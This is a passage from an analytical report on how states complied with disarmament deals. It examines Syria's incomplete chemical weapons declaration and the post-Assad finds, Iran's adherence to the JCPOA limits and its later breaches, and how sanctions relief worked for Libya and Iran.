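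Much of the dispute concerned large quantities of agent and munitions that Syria said it had destroyed or used up before it joined the Convention. It said, for example, that it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones. Inspectors could not verify this. The bombs could have been hidden, or disposed of without good records, and the Assad government gave inspectors little that would help them determine which.

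Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW resume its work. By May 2026, according to the OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the declared chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed. But inspectors had raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014, and only seven had been resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of agent and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. It had visited just over 20 locations since March 2025. The OPCW concluded that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

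### What turned up after Assad

The first physical evidence came from buried barrels. Samples taken in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and more samples in January 2026 showed a second. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* describes a find from autumn 2025 as evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site.

In May 2026 inspectors in Syria's northern coastal and central areas found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. A Syrian official told Reuters that the finds included more than 70 munitions, raw ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing it, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026). Inspectors also found hexamine, a stabilising additive whose traces investigators had long treated as a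 sign of Syrian sarin.

The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records how Security Council members disagreed about the discovery. Britain called it further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world, and France said the discovery was only starting to reveal how much he had hidden. Russia accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame and wanted the finds checked. Asking for checks is fair with any inspectorate, but Syria's new government had itself guided the inspectors and soon declared the weapons in writing.

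In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. The 2021 decision suspending those rights had required Syria to first complete every measure asked of it in 2020, and in May the OPCW had reported that Syria had completed none of them. But in November 2025 the OPCW's members had let the Council take partial progress into account, so the Council could reward the new government for cooperating well before anyone could confirm that the work was complete.

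Destruction began in August 2026 at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, and Syria announced it at the UN Security Council on 3 September. Inspectors had checked the stored weapons against the new declaration and watched workers destroy 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction in Syria the OPCW had verified since 2014. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that the bombs belonged to "category three", which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for releasing chemicals. The American delegate said the weapons due for destruction included M4000 bombs, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun, and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Ghouta.

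The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, gave its latest position on 24 November. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), from Syria's state news agency, reports that she confirmed the 42 bombs had been destroyed. It also reports her saying that in early November a team had identified more equipment that it believed had served to make or use chemical weapons. A day earlier, a Syrian minister told the same conference that Syria had destroyed a first "chemical missile" under OPCW supervision, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). He may have meant the August operation, since Dallafior reportedly mentioned only the bombs.

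### Two verdicts on the deal

Supporters of the 2013 deal say that it kept about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from further use. The deal succeeded in eliminating those chemicals. Without it, they would have stayed in a country where the government had already used sarin and the Islamic State group was about to seize large areas. Later attacks also support this view. International investigators have not attributed any sarin attack to the government between Ghouta and March 2017, and in those years it turned to chlorine, which is much less deadly. The government would have had less reason to do so if its army still had hundreds of tonnes of DF, a sarin precursor.

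Critics say that Assad gave up the declared stock to protect the rest. The sarin attacks of 2017 and the finds of 2026 leave little doubt that the declaration was incomplete, but the critics are also claiming that he left things out on purpose and meant to keep them as a reserve.

Assad would have had good reason to hide part of his chemical stockpile. A stockpile can be divided, whereas the compliance inequality assumes that a government either keeps a weapon or gives it up. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole arsenal was worth 30 to him, that a small hidden reserve accounted for 10 of that, and that punishment was worth −100. If refusing the deal carried a 50 percent chance of punishment, refusal was worth 30 − 50, or −20. Declaring everything was worth 0. Declaring most of it, with a 5 percent chance of punishment for hiding the rest, was worth 10 − 5, or 5, the best of the three.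 The threat of air strikes was strong enough to make him give up most of the stockpile, but nobody made a comparable threat about what inspectors might miss.

If Syria left about 6 percent of its chemicals out of its declaration, the same share as Libya, it kept around 80 tonnes. Even a large bomb holds only a few hundred kilograms, so removing the other 94 percent could still have left Syria with enough for hundreds of attacks.

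But nobody has yet found a reserve of that size. The 70 or so munitions compare with about 1,230 in the original declaration, and the 42 destroyed so far held no agent. Some may have been leftovers that a unit never reported, and the barrels had deteriorated badly, which would be unusual for a reserve meant for use. On the present evidence, both verdicts are partly right. The deal removed most of what Assad could have used. He very probably held some back deliberately, since his air force was dropping sarin less than three years after the last shipment, but how much he kept is still unknown.

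Several kinds of evidence could settle more of this:

- Production records would let inspectors do for chemicals what the IAEA did for South Africa's uranium, by comparing everything Syria ever made or imported with what it declared, used and destroyed. Syria's UN delegate said in June that his government had handed over more than 60,000 pages. The sums will be rougher than for uranium, because chemicals decay and armies do not weigh what they drop.
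- Dates matter for the question of motive. If the hidden munitions and sarin ingredients date from before September 2013, Syria left them out of its declaration. If they are newer, it may have declared nearly everything and rebuilt later, which would be a failure of monitoring more than of the original deal.
- Orders from the autumn of 2013 would be the most direct proof. An instruction to move bombs before inspectors came, or to leave a site off the list, would show a plan. The 18 suspects whom Syria has arrested may know of one, and in September its government was preparing the first trial over chemical attacks.

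Some of this evidence is already disappearing. According to a United Nations summary, a speaker at a Security Council meeting in March 2026 warned that the war had buried many sites in rubble and that former officials were unlikely to tell the truth. Syria says Israeli attacks have forced inspectors to cancel visits. In January 2026 the OPCW visited the Aleppo area, where 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site Syria had reported to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation but had not explained by late May where the cylinders went.

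## Iran's compliance from 2015 to 2018

Under the JCPOA, Iran kept its nuclear programme but accepted limits on it, most of them for 10 or 15 years, whereas Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons entirely. Inspectors therefore had to keep checking that Iran stayed within the limits. Their figures for the main limits are hard to dispute. The disagreements were mostly about uranium left out of the count and places that inspectors did not visit.

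### The limits and the year of warning

A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium enriched to about 90 percent uranium-235, while power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium suitable for weapons. Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium.

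The limits below come from the text attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Most of the earlier figures come from *Uranium*, a chapter in a Belfer Center guide to the deal.

| | Before the deal | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, the main enrichment plant | About 16,500 centrifuges installed | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1, for 10 years | Slow down any attempt to make bomb material |
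| Enrichment level | Nearly 20 percent until January 2014 | 3.67 percent for 15 years | Keep uranium far below weapons grade |
| Stock of enriched uranium hexafluoride | About 7.6 tonnes, and more in other forms | 300 kg, counting other forms, for 15 years | Remove a head start |
| Fordow, the underground plant near Qom | About 3,000 centrifuges | 1,044, and no uranium for 15 years | End enrichment at the site hardest to attack |
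| Arak reactor | Unfinished, 40 megawatts | Old core disabled, new design of up to 20 megawatts | Cut plutonium output |
| Heavy water | No cap | 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once the new reactor ran | Leave none for a second reactor |

The redesigned Arak reactor would have held about 850 grams of plutonium-239 at the end of a fuel cycle, roughly a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity. Iran also promised to send the spent fuel abroad.

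The uranium limits had to give the United States the year of warning it wanted. Negotiators measured this warning as "breakout time", the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb, and they assumed Iran would make it at its known plants.

The deal needed several limits together to keep Iran about a year away from enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The permitted stock contained at most 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. Iran would therefore have had to start mostly from natural uranium, and enriching that to 3.67 percent takes roughly 70 percent of the total effort. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units, and one bomb's worth takes about 5,000. *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) puts the output of an IR-1 centrifuge at less than one unit a year, so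 5,060 machines would need about a year. Using the permitted stock might save two months, but rearranging the centrifuges to make weapons-grade uranium would take up some of that time. Without the cap on the stockpile, Iran's old stockpile would have given it a long head start, and nearly 20,000 machines could soon have replaced that stockpile if the deal had not capped them too.

Some outside experts thought Iran could shorten its breakout time by a few more months, for instance by reinstalling centrifuges from storage. A larger flaw was that the measure assumed Iran would use a declared plant. American officials had long thought a secret one more likely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). They used breakout time partly because it was unclassified and helped them win support for the deal. A former White House official described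 the one-year breakout time as time to organise an international response, so it was useful only if other governments would respond.

### How inspectors watched the programme

A secret plant would need uranium, centrifuges and probably imported parts, so the monitoring covered all three. The deal let inspectors check for 25 years that all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate went to a declared conversion plant. It also let them count the rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, and watch the equipment that made them for 20 years.

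Inspectors could visit Natanz and Fordow daily on request. Instruments on the pipes continuously measured the enrichment level, and electronic seals transmitted their status to inspectors. Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* reports that the IAEA put the cost at €9.2 million a year, which member states at first covered entirely through voluntary contributions.

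Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, though its parliament had not ratified it. Iran resumed following a rule that required it to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. It had dropped that rule in 2007 and later cited that decision to justify not reporting Fordow.

Iran had to import nuclear equipment, and listed goods with both nuclear and civilian uses, through a procurement channel. The selling country had to submit each proposed sale to a working group of the P5+1 and Iran. One member's objection stopped the sale unless the parties later approved it by consensus. The Security Council also had to approve the sale. This made smuggling easier to judge, because buying a listed item outside the channel broke the deal whatever Iran meant to do with it.

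The JCPOA also set a timetable for disputes over undeclared sites:

1. The IAEA told Iran why a site concerned it and asked for an explanation. This step had no deadline.
2. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the IAEA could request access. The two then had 14 days to agree on a visit or some other way to settle the matter.
3. If they failed, the Joint Commission, made up of the eight parties to the deal, had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by five votes.
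4. Iran had 3 more days to carry it out.

If Iran refused inspectors access to a site, five of the eight members of the deal's Joint Commission could vote to require it. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union held five of the votes, so Russia and China could not protect Iran as they could in the Security Council. But the process could take up to 24 days, which was long enough for Iran to empty a building before inspectors arrived.

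### What the IAEA found

Iran did most of the dismantling before it received the main sanctions relief. By 16 January 2016 it had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and got rid of 98 percent of its enriched uranium, according to the Washington-based Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran sold some of the uranium to Russia. Workers removed the Arak reactor's core vessel and filled the vessel's openings with concrete. *Implementation Day Report*, by Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, complained that the IAEA gave few details but accepted that extensive limits were now in place.

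Erästö's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* counts thirteen consecutive IAEA reports, the last four from 2018, that verified Iran's compliance. Strictly speaking, the agency reports its findings and each government decides whether they amount to compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2018) quotes an April 2018 report by the American State Department, which found that Iran "continued to adhere" to its commitments during 2017. President Trump withdrew from the deal the next month.

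The uranium figures are easy to misread. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) gives Iran's stock on 18 August 2018 as 139.4 kilograms. That is the weight of the uranium alone, whereas the 300-kilogram limit is for uranium hexafluoride, in which each uranium atom comes with six of fluorine. Using their atomic weights, 238.03 and 19.00, the limit converts to:

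300 × 238.03 ÷ (238.03 + 6 × 19.00) = 202.8 kilograms of uranium

Iran was therefore at 69 percent of its limit. Comparing 139.4 kilograms directly with 300 would wrongly suggest 46 percent. DW's *Iran still complying with nuclear deal, says IAEA* made this mistake with the May 2019 figure of 174.1 kilograms, which was 86 percent of the limit. The August 2018 stock was small for making a bomb, since it contained at most 5.1 kilograms of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity.

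The IAEA did report that Iran exceeded a limit twice, both times by holding more than 130 tonnes of heavy water. On 17 February 2016 Iran had 130.9 tonnes, and it shipped out 20 tonnes a week later. On 8 November it had 130.1 tonnes, and it soon sent 11 tonnes to Oman. Heavy water cannot fuel a bomb, and Iran had no working reactor at Arak to use it in, so neither excess brought Iran closer to a bomb.

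Albright and Stricker object that the second heavy-water excess was deliberate. Inspectors told Iran on 25 October that it had reached the cap, and the agency's head raised the matter on 2 November. Iran kept producing, although it could have poured the surplus into a river. The objection is fair as a point about Iran's attitude, but money may explain the excess better than any nuclear plan. The United States had bought 32 tonnes of Iranian heavy water that year for $8.6 million, so Iran had a financial reason to keep the surplus.

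### What critics disputed

Albright and Stricker, of the Institute for Science and International Security, made the most detailed case against the official record, arguing that the IAEA's reports had become too sparse for outsiders to check. Their best example was the 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium. The Joint Commission had privately exempted some enriched uranium that it judged Iran could not easily recover. In the summer of 2016, a senior Russian official said that uranium left in pipes and equipment had taken Iran over the limit. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Reports on Iran Nuclear Deal* reports that Iran came close to the limit again in early 2017, before a large amount stuck in pipes was reclassified as unrecoverable.

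The IAEA did become more open. It circulated the Joint Commission's decisions to its members in December 2016 and January 2017, and its later reports broke down the enriched uranium stock by chemical form. Of the 139.4 kilograms, 115.5 were in hexafluoride and the rest in oxides, fuel and scrap. It still did not publish how much material was exempted from the limit. Iran thus stayed under the limit as the parties chose to count it. START I's agreed counting rules also missed some warheads, but those rules were published in the treaty.

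Advanced centrifuges caused another dispute. Iran could test a few of them if it mixed the enriched and depleted uranium back together afterwards, so that it kept no enriched uranium. In late 2016 Albright and Stricker learned that Iran was feeding uranium into ten IR-6 centrifuges. Iran's research plan allowed this after the first year, but it was unclear whether that year had started in October 2015 or January 2016. At worst, Iran started a few months early, with machines that together could enrich about as much uranium as 75 IR-1s. The IAEA found Iran's centrifuge research within the limits throughout 2018.

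In May 2019 the IAEA stopped reporting that Iran's centrifuge research complied with the deal. Its report said Iran had installed "up to 33" IR-6 machines. NBC Los Angeles compared this with the deal's terms, which would allow Iran to test up to 30, but only years later. Research on even a few machines matters because engineers keep what they learn after inspectors put the centrifuges into storage. State Department officials later judged that even a full return to the JCPOA would give less than a year's warning before Iran could produce enough nuclear material for a bomb, because Iran had gained experience with better machines.

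Critics had a stronger case about military sites. Section T of the JCPOA banned work on the bomb itself, including special detonators and computer models of nuclear explosions. In *Analysis of the IAEA's Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, Albright and Stricker (2017) pointed out that the IAEA had not visited any military site in Iran since January 2016. They contrasted this with South Africa, where inspectors had gone back to old weapons sites from time to time. Iran had claimed its military sites were off-limits, but Yukiya Amano, the head of the agency, rejected that claim in August 2017 and said inspectors had access to all locations, civilian or military, according to The Iran Primer. The agency's later reports said inspectors had been to every place they "needed to visit". Protests in July 2018 suggested that these places included two universities, according to the Arms Control Association's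 *Iran Continues to Meet JCPOA Limits, Despite Sanctions*.

These statements are good evidence that Iran had not turned inspectors away, but much weaker evidence that it kept to Section T. Amano himself said the agency needed guidance on how to check that part of the deal, and the agency's legal authority is limited where no nuclear material is involved. Nobody produced proof of banned weapons work in these years, but the inspectors had little ability to find it.

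In 2018 Israel seized Iranian files on past nuclear weapons work, which Iran had always denied doing. The IAEA's Board had closed its own inquiry into that work in December 2015. An American diplomat later told the Board that the files showed Iran had "sought to preserve the information and expertise" from the programme. The files do not show that Iran broke any JCPOA limit, because they concern a programme that, by the American government's own assessment, ended in 2003. However, Iran chose to keep its records, while South Africa had destroyed its weapon drawings. That choice suggests Iran wanted to be able to resume the work.

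In September 2018 Israel also named a warehouse in the Turquz-Abad district of Tehran as a storage site for nuclear equipment. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019), from FDD, a think tank critical of the deal, says that Iran had emptied the site that summer. The IAEA nevertheless reported in 2019 that it had found processed natural uranium at an undeclared location, probably this warehouse. Iran's declaration was therefore incomplete. Because the uranium was natural, the find does not point to hidden enrichment, but it supports the IAEA's caution. Throughout these years the agency described its search for undeclared material as "ongoing" and never concluded that there was none.

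The last complaint was about the deal's terms, not whether Iran kept them. The cap on centrifuges would start to loosen in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment and stocks would end five years later. Experts quoted in *Uranium* expected breakout time to return by then to two or three months, or even fall to a few weeks. Defenders of the deal answered that without one Iran could reach that point much sooner. Albright and Stricker shared the worry but kept it separate from compliance. They noted that Trump refused to certify the deal to Congress in October 2017 because he thought it gave Iran too much for too little, and that he did not cite an uncorrected breach as the legal ground.

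### From compliance to breach

The United States announced its withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and brought back its sanctions in August and November. Iran stayed under the main limits for almost 14 months after the announcement. The IAEA's figures show when Iran exceeded them. Some of those figures are taken from reports by the Arms Control Association, DW and The Jerusalem Post (*Iran's enriched uranium stock grows well past deal cap*).

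| Report | Enriched uranium (limit 202.8 kg) |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | 123.9 kg |
| August 2018 | 139.4 kg |
| November 2018 | 149.4 kg |
| February 2019 | 163.8 kg |
| May 2019 | 174.1 kg |
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 kg |
| August 2019 | 241.6 kg |

For a year, Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew by about 4 kilograms a month. Between 20 May and 1 July 2019 it grew by 31 kilograms, more than five times as fast, so Iran plainly meant to exceed the cap. President Hassan Rouhani had announced this on 8 May, the anniversary of the American withdrawal. The Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief* reports him saying that Iran would no longer respect the cap on its stock, and that in 60 days it would also exceed the cap on enrichment unless the remaining parties delivered the economic benefits it had been promised.

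Sixty days later, on 7 July, Iran told the IAEA that it was changing the enrichment level at Natanz. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) confirmed the breach the next day from the monitors on the pipes. Iran said the new level was about 4.5 percent. In September it stopped observing the limits on centrifuge research, and by November it was enriching uranium at Fordow again.

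This timing suggests that Iran had been complying in return for sanctions relief. The JCPOA itself records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. In August 2018 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called the deal "merely a means for preserving our national interests". Iran then seems to have waited to see whether Europe could make up for the lost trade. Erästö mentions that the United States had let eight large customers keep buying Iranian oil for 180 days from November 2018. Those exemptions were due to expire in early May 2019, within days of Rouhani's ultimatum.

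Iran's breaches look like bargaining. Iran announced each step in advance and let inspectors measure it, which a government rushing to build a bomb would probably not have done. The first breach exceeded the uranium limit by 2.2 kilograms. The Iran Primer judged that the breaches up to August were reversible and made little difference to breakout time, because Iran would have needed about four times as much uranium for one weapon.

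Iran's long-term aims are harder to determine. Its leaders may have cared mainly about trade and been content with a civilian programme. Or they may have meant to keep the option of a bomb, and accepted the limits because they gave up little by doing so, since most of the centrifuges were only in storage and the caps would expire. In either case Iran would have complied only while the deal brought economic benefits, so the timing of its compliance does not show which explanation is right. The timing does count against the idea that pressure alone kept Iran within the limits, because American pressure rose sharply from August 2018 and Iran exceeded the limits within a year.

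## Sanctions relief and promises to states that complied

Libya and Iran both agreed to give up weapons work in exchange for an end to sanctions. In the compliance inequality, this relief is rR, the value of the reward times the chance of receiving it. Either the value or the chance can fall short, because a government can lift its own sanctions but cannot make banks and companies return to a country they have left, or stop its successors from reimposing the sanctions.

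### How relief works

Primary sanctions bind the people and companies of the country that imposes them. Secondary sanctions shut foreign companies out of the American market if they deal with the sanctioned state. The United States had barred most of its own trade with Iran since the 1990s, so the relief it offered in 2015 was mostly relief from secondary sanctions.

*Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution* (Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret, 2021) describes ways to ease sanctions, from goodwill gestures to full termination. The main ones differ in how easily the sanctioning government can reverse them.

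| Form of relief | What the government does | How it can reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Leaves the law in place but does not apply the penalty for a set period | Let the waiver lapse |
| Licence | Permits certain kinds of business | Revoke the licence |
| Delisting | Takes a person or company off the sanctions list | Put the name back |
| Suspension | Stops applying the sanctions, for a fixed term or indefinitely | Decline to renew a fixed term, or decide to end an indefinite one |
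| Lifting | Abolishes the sanctions | Pass a new law, order or resolution |

An American president can revoke sanctions that rest on executive orders. Where Congress has written sanctions into law, the president can usually only waive them, often for six months at a time. On 16 January 2016 the Obama administration eased sanctions on Iran by revoking executive orders, delisting people and companies, issuing general licences and waiving penalties on foreign firms (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The next president could undo these steps without a vote in Congress, because none of them had required one.

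Trade may not return even when the law allows it. Peez (2026) explains in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that banks and firms often obey sanctions more strictly than they have to, because the rules are complex and they fear breaking them by accident. Most international payments involve a bank with American branches or clear in dollars, which exposes foreign banks to American penalties. The United States also kept its secondary sanctions on Iran over terrorism, human rights and missiles, so a foreign bank still had to work out which Iranian customers it could safely serve.

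Giving relief in stages can protect both sides. Suppose a government's weapon is worth 30 to it and the relief on offer is worth 60. If it hands over everything first and the sanctioning states back out, it loses 30. If they split the exchange into six steps, the government risks only 5 at a time, and the sanctioning states never give more than 10 before they see the next step. This protection runs out at the last step, when the disarmed state has nothing left to withhold. It also protects one side more than the other if only one can reverse its steps. Libya's equipment left the country within months, whereas Iran kept its centrifuges in storage and could reinstall them.

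*Ending Economic Sanctions in the Shadow of Bargaining Problems* (Cilizoglu, 2023) describes the sanctioning states' own fear, that relief may strengthen a target that then goes back on its word. This happened in Haiti. In August 1993 the Security Council suspended all its sanctions indefinitely, after the military government agreed to let the elected president return. The government seems to have used the pause to stockpile weapons, and it blocked the arrival of UN peacekeepers. The Council reimposed the sanctions in October.

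But relief that is easy to reverse is worth less. Clingendael's *The Complex Road to Undoing Sanctions Regimes* (2025) lists reversibility versus credibility as one of the trade-offs policymakers face. If investors expect a 20 percent chance each year that sanctions will return, the chance of five years without them is about 33 percent (0.8^5). A trader who can sell a cargo of oil in a month may accept that risk, but a company planning a new oil field probably will not.

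### Research on rewards

The political scientist Miroslav Nincic has made the fullest case for rewards. *The Logic of Positive Engagement* (Nincic 2006) distinguishes "trading carrots", which are offered in exchange for a particular concession, from "catalytic carrots", which change what a government wants by strengthening domestic groups that gain from trade. He argues that both work best when a government's hold on power is weak and it needs new supporters, and that a secure government has little use for them.

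He compares Iraq in the 1980s with Libya around 2000. The United States took Iraq off its terrorism list, gave it intelligence on Iran, and guaranteed $1.1 billion in credit for American farm goods in both 1988 and 1989. Saddam Hussein, whose rule was secure, continued his nuclear and chemical programmes and invaded Kuwait in 1990. Qaddafi, who faced high unemployment, clashes with Islamists and rumours of coups, made a deal.

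A simpler explanation for the failure in Iraq is that Saddam had little reason to think the credit depended on his conduct, since Iraq kept receiving it after using chemical weapons on Kurdish villages in 1988. It is also unclear how weak Qaddafi's position was, since Libya's oil revenue roughly doubled in the years before he disarmed.

Nincic (2010), in *Getting What You Want*, looks at North Korea and Iran as well as Libya, and finds that threats and sanctions were relatively ineffective in all three. This is hard to reconcile with what Libya and Iran asked for. The main reward offered to each was an end to sanctions, which had value only because sanctions had been imposed.

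Randall Newnham's *Carrots, sticks, and bombs* (2009) compares the threat of invasion with sanctions and incentives as explanations for Libya's decision to disarm. According to a Korea Economic Institute paper, most observers credited sanctions and incentives, but a similar mixture seemed to fail with North Korea. Rewards therefore cannot be enough, even if Libya would not have disarmed without them.

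Hudáková and her co-authors studied 11 cases in which the UN, the European Union or the United States eased sanctions. They judged every case except Haiti at least a partial success, and found that conditional or time-limited suspensions secured compliance better than open-ended ones. But they set a low bar for success, counting Myanmar even though the army's later abuses brought sanctions back. They also included only cases where sanctions were eased, so the study cannot show how those governments would have behaved without relief.

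Relief often comes to states that have not complied. Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel's *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* covers 399 sets of sanctions and finds that governments had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018. Yet Hudáková and colleagues cite other work by the same authors suggesting that fewer than half end with any degree of compliance. That weakens relief as a reward because, as Coe argued about American offers to France and Pakistan, a government has no reason to make concessions for something it expects to get anyway. GIGA (2019), a German research institute, recommends easing sanctions gradually against clear and feasible milestones, which would at least tie each benefit to something the target did.

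### What Libya received

The UN imposed its sanctions on Libya over terrorism, so lifting them was not a reward for disarmament. In November 1993 the Security Council said it would suspend them if Libya handed over the Lockerbie suspects and satisfied France over the bombing of a second airliner. It suspended them as promised in April 1999 and lifted them permanently on 12 September 2003, after Libya had accepted responsibility and agreed to pay the victims' families, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Qaddafi had therefore seen the Council honour one bargain three months before he announced the next, on disarmament, which may have made the American offer easier to believe.

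American relief did depend on the weapons, and it came in steps.

| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| February 2004 | Let Americans travel to Libya and companies negotiate their return |
| April 2004 | Eased trade and stopped applying its 1996 law against foreign investors in Libyan oil |
| June 2004 | Restored direct diplomatic relations |
| September 2004 | Ended most of the remaining economic sanctions |
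| May and June 2006 | Restored full relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism |

Leverett wrote in January 2004 that American officials had suggested the sanctions might be lifted by the end of that year, and most of them were. But Ludovica Castelli reports in a Stimson Center article that by late 2004 Libyan officials were frustrated that weapons sales and security assurances had not materialised. Libya was also still on the terrorism list, which carried its own sanctions. Officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 complained that the economy had not revived and that other governments treated them as second-class members of international bodies. She writes in a Wilson Center article that they also felt humiliated by talk that Qaddafi had disarmed for fear of ending up like Saddam.

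The United States seems to have delivered what it clearly promised, roughly on time. The quarrel was over what the negotiators had left vague. Braut-Hegghammer says that American and British negotiators signalled they would sell Libya military equipment, but that it remains unclear exactly what they promised or how each side understood it. A written list of rewards might have prevented some of this resentment, but Qaddafi would also have seen from it in advance that he was not getting a security guarantee.

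### What Iran received

Sanctions had damaged Iran's economy. Its crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million by mid-2013, and its economy shrank by 9 percent in the two years to March 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). More than $120 billion of its reserves was in foreign banks, where Iran could not access it.

Sanctions relief in January 2016 reversed much of this. Oil exports returned almost to their old level, the economy grew by about 7 percent in 2016, and foreign manufacturers sold Iran new airliners. The released money was worth less than the headline figure because Iran owed much of it to creditors; the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2016) put the net amount at nearly $60 billion. The Service also thought the relief had helped President Rouhani win re-election in May 2017. That is some evidence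 for Nincic's catalytic effect, since Rouhani had tied his political standing to the deal.

Sanctions relief for Iran lasted less than three years. After President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal, US officials revoked the licences and waivers, gave companies time to wind down their business, and finished restoring the sanctions on 5 November, according to the Atlantic Council's *A Road Map of the Re-Imposed Sanctions* (2019). Iran was still within the deal's main limits at the time. Major companies left and Iran fell into a severe recession, the Congressional Research Service (2020) reports.

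European governments opposed the American decision to reimpose sanctions on Iran, and in January 2019 they created a mechanism for trading with Iran despite the sanctions. But a large European company that stayed in Iran could lose access to the American market, and its own government had no comparable benefit to offer. When one member of a coalition controls access to the dollar, the others cannot guarantee sanctions relief without that member's cooperation.

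The American government said it wanted to make Iran negotiate a new deal covering more than its nuclear programme. Iran had met the nuclear demand, but the United States brought back the nuclear sanctions to press its other demands. Pauly describes this problem, in which a coercer has several demands and only one punishment.

### From relief to war

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and his forces began to put the revolt down. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO aircraft bombed Qaddafi's army for the next seven months, and rebels captured and killed him in October. Some of the governments that had welcomed his disarmament eight years earlier helped overthrow him.

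Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a 12-day war that the United States joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the attack began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

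On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Peez notes that in mid-May the Trump administration temporarily waived sanctions on buying Iranian oil to limit the economic damage from the closure. Iran thus gained some oil sanctions relief during a war, after losing it while complying, which gives states less reason to comply.

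Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. The agency puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms but has been unable to verify it since June 2025, though it should normally check such material every month. The only Iranian site it has inspected since June is the Bushehr power station, in September. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

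The 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven times the IAEA's significant quantity. Iran's whole enriched uranium stock in August 2018 contained at most 5.1 kilograms of uranium-235. The limits are gone, and so is the inspectors' knowledge of what Iran holds, which may be harder to restore. If inspectors return and find less than 440.9 kilograms, they will have to work out whether the rest is under rubble or somewhere else.

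Iran says that talks on resuming inspections cannot proceed while the American president is threatening to attack its nuclear sites. It has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this complaint, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is could also serve as a target list. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's behaviour "stonewalling" and say that no technical reason prevents a visit. They are probably right about that, but Iran could still fear another attack. A government that wanted to hide uranium would say the same things, so Iran's motive cannot be determined from its statements. How it behaves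 once the threats have credibly ended would be better evidence.

### Did disarmament leave them exposed?

Many people conclude that these governments were attacked because they had given up their best protection. During the NATO bombing, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi told Russian television that the lesson, for other countries too, was that "you have to be strong" and never trust NATO. Castelli groups Libya with Iran and Ukraine. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it.

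Others answer that the attacks on Libya and Iran had different causes. NATO intervened in Libya because Qaddafi was making war on his own people, and by 2025 Iran had far exceeded the nuclear limits it once observed. South Africa gave up completed nuclear weapons, and nobody attacked it.

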